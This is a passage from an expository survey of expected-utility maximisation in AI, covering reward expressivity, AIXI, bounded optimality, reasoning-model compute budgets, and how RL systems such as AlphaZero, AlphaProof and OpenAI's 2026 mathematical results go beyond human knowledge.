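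Other measures of risk also conflict with independence. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Its score is its average total minus three times the variance of the total. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, which gives a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1 and its score is 1.

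Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and say that adding the first reward to the state solves the problem. This allows a step-wise reward to make the second policy optimal, but no amount of memory will produce a reward whose expected sum ranks every lottery as the score does. The score ranks a certain 2 above a certain 1, and a certain 1 above an even chance of 1 or 2, which violates independence. An agent that has received 1 and then turns down another 1 is also hard to defend as prudent, so the axiom seems more reasonable than the goal here.

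*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method for many such goals. The agent keeps a running total of past rewards, called its stock, as part of the state. After each step it adds the new reward to the stock and divides the result by the discount factor, which keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. The agent also estimates the whole distribution of its future return, not just the average. It can then maximise the average of its worst results, for example, or keep its return close to a target. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various final scores on request. The method can optimise some objectives that ordinary value iteration cannot, even when value iteration also has the stock in its state.

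### Objectives that cannot be traded off

An autonomous taxi should be safe, be punctual and use little energy. If its designer can say how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, a weighted sum of the three measures works as the reward. Skalse and Abate proved that a weighted sum is the only way to combine several rewards into one that ranks all policies correctly. Some goals can't be written this way. For example, an agent that collects food and water might want the smaller of the two totals to be as large as possible. It should collect whichever it has less of, so no fixed weights can express its goal.

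A designer may also want safety to take absolute priority. This violates continuity, as Gustafsson's candy-bar example did. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) covers the case where one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. Two numbers then replace the single reward at each step. The agent compares policies by their probability of staying safe, and considers ordinary reward only to break ties. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a large reward when the other direction is safer, but pursues it when both directions are equally dangerous.

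Ranking policies by safety first, and using reward only to break ties, works well if many policies are equally safe. In an uncertain environment, two policies will rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the agent will give up any amount of reward for a tiny gain in safety. A designer who finds that absurd would accept slightly more risk for enough reward, and can use a large penalty for unsafe outcomes instead.

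### Limits that the agent must respect

Another common approach is to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a company's fast delivery route earns 10 per trip and damages 20% of parcels, while its careful route earns 4 and damages none. The company may damage at most 10% of parcels on average. Its best policy is to send half the trips by each route, which earns an average of 7 per trip and damages 10% of parcels.

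A fine for each damaged parcel cannot reproduce this policy reliably. If the fine is below 30, the robots do best by always taking the fast route. If it is above 30, they do best by always taking the careful one. At exactly 30, both routes are worth 4, so every mixture of them is equally good, including always taking the fast route, which breaks the limit. For any step-wise reward in an MDP, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness, but a goal with a limit may require it.

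The limit also violates independence. The company prefers the careful route to the fast one, because using only the fast one would damage too many parcels. But if half the robots stay in the depot, earning and damaging nothing, the company prefers to send the rest by the fast route, because this earns an average of 5 and damages 10%, while the careful route earns 2. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that goals with such limits do not always fit their conditions.

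Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that living things have many goals of this kind. An animal may have to gather food while keeping its risk of death below a set level, and its temperature and acidity must stay within survivable limits. They accept the theorem and agree that several drives are not in themselves a problem, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number. They object that a drive often sets a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise.

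That argument is stronger than their case against completeness, which relies on evolution producing organisms in different niches that nobody can rank as better or worse. Even if nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, that does not show that any individual organism has gaps in its preferences.

### Is the fault in the rewards or in the goals?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions they think researchers accept too readily. They credit it with guiding much of the field's success, and recommend treating it with more care instead of abandoning it. They mainly object to the completeness axiom. Someone may be unable to compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast, but a reward function has to place both on one scale. They also object that the independence axiom excludes risk-sensitive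 goals, citing Allais's choices.

A defender can reply that the theorem states which goals a reward can express, so a goal that breaks an axiom does not refute it. The disagreement is then about whether a goal has to satisfy the axioms. Evidence that people choose inconsistently does not settle this, just as it does not settle whether people should maximise expected utility.

The reply is more convincing for some axioms than for others. The objection about risk is too broad, because Bernoulli's merchant is averse to risk and still satisfies independence. Only people whose caution resembles Allais's choices, or a penalty on variance, have to reject independence. Completeness is harder to defend, since an agent that cannot compare some options can still avoid sure losses. A designer who gives such an agent a single reward settles comparisons that the people it serves may have left open.

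The fifth axiom is hardly a requirement of rationality, since it isn't irrational to want a matching pair of shoes. Whether that goal satisfies the axiom depends on what the designer includes in the state, and a state that recorded the whole history would always be enough. A language model that only answers questions already has such a state, so its final score can reflect any feature of the answer. The reward hypothesis is therefore close to true for goals that satisfy the four basic axioms, provided the agent can remember enough.

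### Other ways to state a goal

Designers can also state goals in other forms. A reward machine is a diagram of a task's stages, with a separate reward function for each move between them, so it could record which shoe is in the box. Temporal logic expresses goals as formulas such as "eventually reach the office and never enter the laboratory". Regularised RL adds a term to the objective that depends on the policy's probabilities, much as the KL penalty does.

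Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found that none was both the most expressive and easy to optimise. Reward machines, temporal logic and regularised RL can each express goals that the other two cannot. The most general forms can express everything that the narrower forms below them can, but the researchers suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise them in general. They also warn that most methods for learning a reward from people assume that a step-wise reward fits what those people want.

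Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences in a language. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two different reward functions have the same meaning if they rank policies the same way. Their survey lists objectives with constraints and some risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than step-wise rewards but still suitable for dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. Goals with the same meaning can also differ in how easy they are to pursue. Someone who wants to eat out less could aim to cook at home more, which has roughly the same result. This is easier to plan because they can start with a single dish instead of considering every restaurant they might avoid.

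## What can the principle ask of a machine with limited computation?

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the agent already knows how it ranks every option, so the difficulty of planning for a goal makes no difference. A real machine has to work out its ranking, and the world changes in the meantime. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of a chess program that always chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Some researchers have responded by describing what an agent with unlimited computation would do, as an ideal for real machines to approximate. Others have asked what is the best that a particular machine can do.

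### AIXI, an ideal agent

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that applies MEU in a world it knows nothing about. It assumes only that some computer program could simulate its environment, including the rewards. It works as follows:

1. Treat every computable environment as a hypothesis, with a starting weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
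2. After each observation, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that observation, as Bayes's rule requires.
3. Work out the expected return of every possible plan, averaging over all the hypotheses by weight, and take the first action of the best plan.

Suppose a 20-bit program describes a series of fair coin tosses, and a 30-bit program describes a fixed pattern of heads and tails. The coin-toss hypothesis starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the other. If the first ten results all fit the pattern, each one halves the weight of the coin-toss hypothesis, and after the tenth the two weights are equal. If further results also fit, the pattern hypothesis has more weight.

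Like other expected-utility maximisers, AIXI needs no separate reward for exploring. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected return averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

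No computer can run AIXI. The agent averages over programs, some of which never produce their next observation, and it cannot complete the average because no algorithm can identify all of these. For some uncomputable quantities, a program can keep improving its answer until it is as close as anyone likes, although nobody can tell when that has happened. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that a useful ideal must be possible to approximate in this way, and prove that AIXI cannot be. One obstacle is that it is hard to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting a value within a small margin of the best, if its designer also defines value over an infinite future in a suitable way.

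AIXI also cannot reason about itself as part of its environment, or about another AIXI, because it is not computable and so none of its hypotheses can contain a copy of it. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses both problems.

### How much depends on the prior

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for an agent that only makes predictions, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

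They construct a language that makes one strange hypothesis very probable. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the strange hypothesis has 99% of the weight, departing from the policy is worth at most 0.01, so AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. While AIXI follows the policy, the strange hypothesis makes the same predictions as the rest of its beliefs, so no observation makes the hypothesis less probable. If the task is to predict a series of bits and the policy gets only every third one right, AIXI will go on scoring 1/3 when random guesses would score 1/2.

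Even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure, given a suitable language. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Designers can add exploration, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling for this. But an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior may have to try actions it has good reason to think disastrous. AIXI, like Savage's theory, therefore does not protect an agent against bad starting beliefs.

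### AIXI without rewards

AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, which cannot represent some goals that satisfy the four basic axioms. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum with a utility function on whole histories, so that a designer could specify the goal directly. The function must be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to its value. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*. The agent should press it eventually, but pressing it one step later is always worth more.

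The change also requires deciding how to interpret programs that stop producing observations. The agent may have died, or the hypothesis may simply make no further predictions, leaving the agent ignorant of what comes next. For the second case, Wyeth and Hutter consider a pessimistic rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

Whether the end of observations means death or ignorance can change which action is best. Suppose the rewards at successive steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A safe action always pays 1, for a total of 1. A risky action pays 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the observations stop before the payment arrives. If stopping means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, so the safe action is better. If stopping means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, the pessimistic agent assumes it will get 1 at every step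 from that step on. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, so it is better than the safe one. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations agree and give standard AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for equating these gaps with death, but they also say that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism.

### Stopping at a good enough option

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that real decision-makers satisfice because of their limits. They search until they find an option that meets a preset standard, or "aspiration level", and then stop. The purpose is to save effort, whereas limiting a powerful machine's search in the name of safety is meant to prevent harm. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's ideas to current AI agents, which generally cannot compute an optimal policy and have to settle for a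 course of action that appears adequate.

The difficulty is in setting the standard, though MEU can determine it in simple cases. Suppose a robot examines routes one at a time, each route is equally likely to have any utility from 0 to 100, and each examination lowers the robot's final utility by 2. If the best route so far is worth *a*, examining another adds (100 − *a*)²/200 on average. This gain equals 2 when *a* is 80, so the robot should take the first route worth at least 80. If each examination lowers utility by 8, the standard falls to 60. In such cases, satisficing with the right standard also maximises expected utility, after subtracting the utility lost to searching. With a badly chosen standard, the agent may give up far more utility than it saves, and Horvitz warned that these losses could be especially serious in high-stakes decisions.

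### Counting the cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good called ordinary MEU "type I" rationality. In "type II" rationality, the agent also takes into account what it loses by deliberating. *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) turned this into a method for choosing how a program should reason. The net value of a computation is the improvement it brings to the decision, minus the loss from the delay and any other losses it causes.

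Suppose a delivery robot is searching for a better route while its parcel waits. The second column below gives the expected utility of the best route it has found, before subtracting the cost of the delay:

| Seconds of search | Best route found | Net value if a second costs 3 | Net value if a second costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 76 | 73 | 66 |
| 2 | 84 | 78 | 64 |
| 3 | 88 | 79 | 58 |
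| 4 | 90 | 78 | 50 |

Each second of delay subtracts 3 from utility when the parcel is ordinary, and the robot should stop planning after three seconds because a fourth would improve the route by only 2. If the parcel is urgent, each second subtracts 10 and the robot should stop after one.

Horvitz's example is a program that advises on an intensive care patient who is struggling to breathe. The program has to estimate the probability of a condition whose treatment is costly or dangerous. More computation makes the estimate more precise, but the patient may get worse in the meantime. The program can choose between a method that is more precise in the long run and one that gives a rough answer sooner. As the case becomes more urgent, the quicker method becomes the better choice, and in an extreme emergency the program should follow a stored rule with almost no calculation.

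To estimate the value of a computation, a program needs probabilities for its possible results. Standard probability theory does not allow for this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including the results of calculations that nobody has done. Levine describes one answer, logical induction, which assigns changing prices to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. No trader with limited computing time and limited losses can make unlimited profits by betting at these prices. This is similar to a Dutch book argument, except that the bettor also has limited computation.

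### Deciding how long to decide

The robot also needs time to work out whether to search for another second, more time to work out whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Horvitz acknowledged this danger of "infinite analytical regress" and expected that designers would often have to limit it by experience or assumption. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. In those cases, a machine that cannot find the best action in time is unlikely to find the best sequence of computations either.

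Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by choosing between programs instead of actions or computations. For a machine M and a set of environments E, with a probability for each, an agent is bounded optimal if its program is

argmax over *l* of V(*l*, M, E)

where *l* ranges over all the programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs *l*. This value already includes the effects of every delay. If a program spends too long deciding how long to think, it acts late and scores badly. It doesn't have to justify its way of thinking while it runs, because the comparison is between finished programs.

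At least one program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most 2^(2²⁶) different programs, so at least one of them has the highest expected score at chess under tournament conditions, even though none can play every move perfectly within the time limit.

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for simple tasks such as sorting mail, where a machine must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose the machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is always 7 seconds, the slowest procedure is best. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing and is worth 0.21 on average. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 ×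 0.5 = 0.25, because the machine can use the first answer if the deadline falls before the second is ready.

For complicated tasks, knowing that a best program exists does not help anyone find it. Russell and Subramanian therefore also propose a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any rival does on the original machine. They show how to build programs that meet this standard for many kinds of deadline at once. But the definition of bounded optimality does not count the resources the designer uses to search for a program.

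### What remains of the principle

Bounded optimality still uses utilities, probabilities and the rule of choosing the highest average, but applies them to the designer's choice of program. MEU therefore remains a foundation for judging designs, though not a rule that the machine must follow in every choice. The best program may contain no utilities at all, and it may sometimes take an action that further calculation would have shown to be worse. It might even have cyclic preferences, if it would lose more by checking for them than it would ever lose to a money pump. Unlike rationality as Gustafsson understands it, bounded optimality depends on both the machine and the environments it is likely to meet.

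For most real systems, nobody can identify the best program, so even bounded optimality is only a standard of comparison. Engineers can still measure which of two programs does better on a given machine. AIXI is further from practice. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text can be viewed as a limited approximation to AIXI's method of prediction, but acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

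### Thinking time in reasoning models

Language models that reason at length before answering have made the amount of computation a practical concern, because every extra token takes time and money. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces current work on this problem to bounded optimality and to research by Russell and Eric Wefald on the value of computation. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions.

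*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) defines the utility of stopping as *y* − λC, where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the number of tokens used, and λ is the penalty per token. This applies Good's type II rationality to a language model. The paper's method learns to predict outcomes separately from λ, so a developer who changes λ has to refit only the stopping rule.

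A model whose current answer is probably right should still continue if the expected improvement justifies the extra computation. *OS-Pruner* (2026) compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing. Suppose another 1,000 tokens are worth using only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points, and two unfinished attempts each have a 60% chance of being right. If those tokens would raise the chance to 70% for one attempt but only 62% for the other, the model should continue the first and stop the second. *Re-FORC* (2025) uses a similar comparison, which reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's computation on mathematics problems by an average of 26% without reducing its accuracy.

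In *MetaCtrl* (2026), Wen, Han and colleagues trained a small model to supervise another model's reasoning. At the end of a paragraph, this controller can let the reasoning continue or instruct the model to give a more concise version, skip unnecessary steps or finish. With one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and shortened the output by 53.3%. With a related 32-billion-parameter model, it shortened the output by about 46% on four benchmarks, but average accuracy fell from 62.3% to 62.1%. The training reward favours shorter attempts only among correct ones, and every wrong answer gets the same penalty regardless of length. The controller therefore has no direct incentive to stop early on a question the model can't answer, which it would have if every token reduced the reward.

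AI agents that work on long tasks must also decide which pieces of work to do. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) assigns these decisions to an explicit part of the agent, and observes that on longer runs making them becomes "work in its own right", which is the regress that Horvitz described. The researchers compared the results of whole agents, much as Russell and Subramanian would recommend. Across four benchmarks and three leading models, the agent with the extra layer of reasoning did better in every comparison at the main budgets.

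## How do maximisers find solutions that their designers did not know?

A real machine only approximates the best policy, but it can still find solutions that its designers did not know, because an objective defines success and leaves the method open. For example, it is easy to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 alone takes some searching. A designer who can't factor the number can therefore still write a program that recognises the right answer. Similarly, the rules of chess determine who has won but not how to win, and a computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody knew how to write.

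### Search, learning and imitation

Suppose a program writes a correct proof of some theorem once in every 1,000 attempts, and a checker recognises correct proofs without error. The chance of at least one correct proof is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. If each attempt takes little compute, search alone can make up for an unreliable program. Learning reduces the number of attempts needed. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to one in ten, 50 attempts give a better than 99% chance, and the program can move on to harder theorems. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the same search will also find those, which is a large part of the danger in optimising a flawed objective.

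Imitation trains a program to match what people did. Suppose experts in a chess position play move A 70% of the time and move B 30%, although B wins more often. A perfect imitator plays B only 30% of the time. A program trained to win will learn to choose B over A. If it tries a move C that no expert plays, and C wins more often still, it will learn to choose C.

An imitator can do somewhat better than the people it copies. When experts make different mistakes, for example, an imitator that picks their most common move in a position will often choose better than a typical expert. But nothing in an imitator's training favours a move that every expert avoids.

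### Backgammon, Go and chess

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM used temporal-difference learning to train a neural network, TD-Gammon, to play backgammon. The program played against itself and received a reward only for the result of each game. It played several opening rolls differently from the way experts recommended, and many strong players later adopted its moves.

AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts at Go, then improved it through self-play. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Move 37 of the second game was one that AlphaGo estimated a human would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of playing. AlphaGo chose it because the search estimated that it would lead to better results than the alternatives, and AlphaGo won the game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues write in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge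 Gap* (2023) that the move completely surprised Lee and the commentators.

AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used no human games at all. It started with the rules and a network whose outputs were random, and repeated four steps:

1. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game.
2. A tree search uses these numbers to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
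3. The program plays a whole game against itself, using the search to choose its moves.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the final result.

The network is still, in a sense, imitating a player, but that player is the network itself aided by search, so it improves whenever the network does. Silver and Sutton argue that training data must improve with the agent in this way, because a strong agent soon outgrows any fixed method of producing examples. They credit AlphaZero with new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

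### Can people learn what AlphaZero knows?

A chess program can beat people without using any ideas that are new to them. Earlier engines relied on human knowledge and won by examining far more variations. Schut and colleagues therefore looked inside AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players lacked.

For each position, the network produces a long list of internal numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that distinguished the plans AlphaZero chose from those its search rejected, and favoured patterns that involved few numbers. They kept a pattern only if it could help another program to choose AlphaZero's moves and contained information missing from human games. They then turned the remaining patterns into chess puzzles.

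In one puzzle, most players would continue their attack on the kingside by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept its advantage. Schut and colleagues suggest that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero had no such expectations.

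Four leading grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers and then tried more puzzles based on the same ideas. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. The sample was small, and the score measured agreement with AlphaZero, not games won. Still, the result suggests that AlphaZero's advantage did not come only from faster calculation, because studying its answers did not make the grandmasters calculate faster.

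### A learning rule that nobody wrote

People worked out Q-learning and the policy gradient by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a system that searches for a learning rule automatically. Many agents each interact with their own environment, and a second neural network, the meta-network, determines how every agent adjusts its policy after new experience. The meta-network's outputs are random at first. The researchers measure how well the agents perform after these adjustments, and change the meta-network in the direction that would have improved that performance.

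The agents in DiscoRL also make predictions whose meaning nobody has specified. The meta-network shapes what they predict, whereas a person decided that a Q-learning agent should predict its return. Some of the predictions turned out to contain information about upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future choices would be.

Oh and colleagues first developed a rule on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then developed another rule using all three collections, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which they had not used to develop either one. Across these benchmarks, the learned rules beat or were competitive with the best existing algorithms. The rules improved as the researchers added more varied and complex environments.

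In the talk abstract *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) calls the discovered algorithms better than any designed by humans. That is a stronger claim than "competitively". People still chose the environments, the rewards and the form of the meta-network, but they did not choose the rule, which worked on tasks very different from those used to discover it.

### New mathematics

In mathematics, a proof checker gives a result as definite as a win or loss in a game. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. According to Silver and Sutton, its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proof system. In 2024 AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problems were new to the program, but people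 already knew how to solve them.

The problem that OpenAI's model solved in May 2026 dates from 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about 2*n* pairs, because each point has four neighbours and each pair uses two points. A grid with a spacing of 1/5 gives about 6*n* pairs, because each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1 (5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25). Erdős used spacings at which many more such sums are equal. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any δ above 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough.

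In *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI (2026) reported arrangements that break this limit for some fixed δ and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of increasingly large number systems, whose extra symmetries produce many more pairs at distance 1.

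Most of the ingredients of the disproof already existed. Number theorists had long known that suitable number systems exist, and these had been used to design codes and pack spheres. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) identify the unlimited growth of the number systems as a novel ingredient. They add that using such systems to look for counterexamples was not altogether new, but that making it work was subtle and most experts probably believed the conjecture. The model's recorded reasoning includes the conclusion "Number fields deserve a closer look", reached after weighing whether their enormous size might be a source of counterexamples instead of a nuisance.

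The nine mathematicians who wrote this paper also shortened and generalised the proof. The model's proof required many prime numbers to meet a condition, and Sawin noticed that one prime was enough. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that takes two older theorems as given.

### Separating training from search

A success like this can come from human knowledge in the training data, from reinforcement learning, or from search while the system works on the problem. OpenAI says the model is a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. The company does not say what reinforcement learning contributed. The model almost certainly learned the number theory from human writing during pretraining, when it was learning to predict text.

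Search played a much larger part in OpenAI's next famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Work on this problem used about 130 billion tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

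Human researchers guided this search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. After about 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity, the researchers gave that solution to the other agents and moved more of them to Navier–Stokes. They also shared insights from each group with the rest. Partway through, they replaced the model with a better-trained version.

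| Result | Human examples | Reinforcement learning | Search during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Expert games | Self-play | Tree search |
| AlphaZero's chess | None | Self-play | Tree search |
| AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs | About 100,000 formal proofs | 100 million further proofs | Search for each proof |
| Unit distance counterexample | Large amounts of text | Contribution not stated | A single attempt |
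| Navier–Stokes proof | Large amounts of text | Contribution not stated | About 10,000 agents |

AlphaZero is the only system in the table that learned without human examples, so its discoveries are the best evidence that reward and search can be enough by themselves. The two results from 2026 show that a system as a whole can go beyond what its designers knew, but not which part was responsible.

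OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that he believed OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it admitted. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

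### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to measure what reinforcement learning adds to a language model. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. With one attempt, it measures reliability, and with hundreds it gives an idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

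For a model with 7 billion parameters, the results on its training problems in mathematics were:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training made the model four times as likely to succeed at the first attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On separate test problems, success at one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images.

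Training can raise the first column much more than the second, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time already has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. Raising the 1% to 50% only increases that chance from 92% to nearly 100%. If training also eliminates a rare but correct approach, the second column falls.

To check whether lucky guesses had inflated the base model's score, the researchers read its reasoning on 25 hard problems that it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model better at finding reasoning it could already produce, but had not added new kinds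 of reasoning. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's worked solutions expanded the set of problems the model could solve.

They suggest two reasons why language models differ from AlphaZero. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. It has to start from human writing, and its attempts then stay close to what is likely given that writing. The training algorithm reinforces this because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts during training, it has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once.

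Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this obstacle in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to identify problems at the edge of a model's reach or just beyond it. They gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a range of difficult problems. Averaged over five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

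This shows that training can move the limit, though the new ideas may have come from the teacher. That would fit Yue and colleagues' finding about worked solutions. Cai and colleagues also cite more favourable studies. In some, longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning, without a teacher's help, expanded what a model could solve. In others, researchers found improvements when they assessed the reasoning as well as the final answer.

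The distinction between adding new abilities and sharpening existing ones is less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task on average once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will complete the task about 35% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but in practice nobody could have got the whole solution by sampling from it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their measure, since random typing would eventually produce any proof.

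Their experiments are good evidence about short training runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters that answer in a single turn. The researchers did not test whether much larger runs would surpass the base model, but they suggested that agents which act repeatedly and learn from the results might do so. Leading developers now train on tasks of that kind, so the 2025 results don't establish a limit for current systems.

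### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that most of the human data that could improve a strong agent has already been used for training or soon will be, and that this data does not contain new theorems or technologies. They imagine an agent that had learned only from human reasoning of 300 years ago. It would think about physics in Newton's terms, and to go further it would have to form hypotheses and test them against the world, as people did.

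Silver and Sutton therefore expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measured consequences. A health assistant might learn over months from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and an agent that designs materials might learn from how strong the materials are. Since no single measurement captures what a user wants, they propose a reward function that combines several measurements according to the user's request and changes if the user is dissatisfied.

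AlphaZero and AlphaProof support this argument, but both had unlimited practice and a definite result to aim for. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents of this kind did not progress from simulations to open-ended problems. The unit distance counterexample complicates their view of human data, because it shows how much remained to be found by combining ideas that people had already published.

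Physical experiments are slower than games. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that an agent could in principle learn by trial and error to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but that a single error could melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer argued that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, whereas real ones always take time and money. Silver agreed that reinforcement learning belongs in areas where a system can learn from small mistakes before it makes a large one.

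### When people cannot follow the solution

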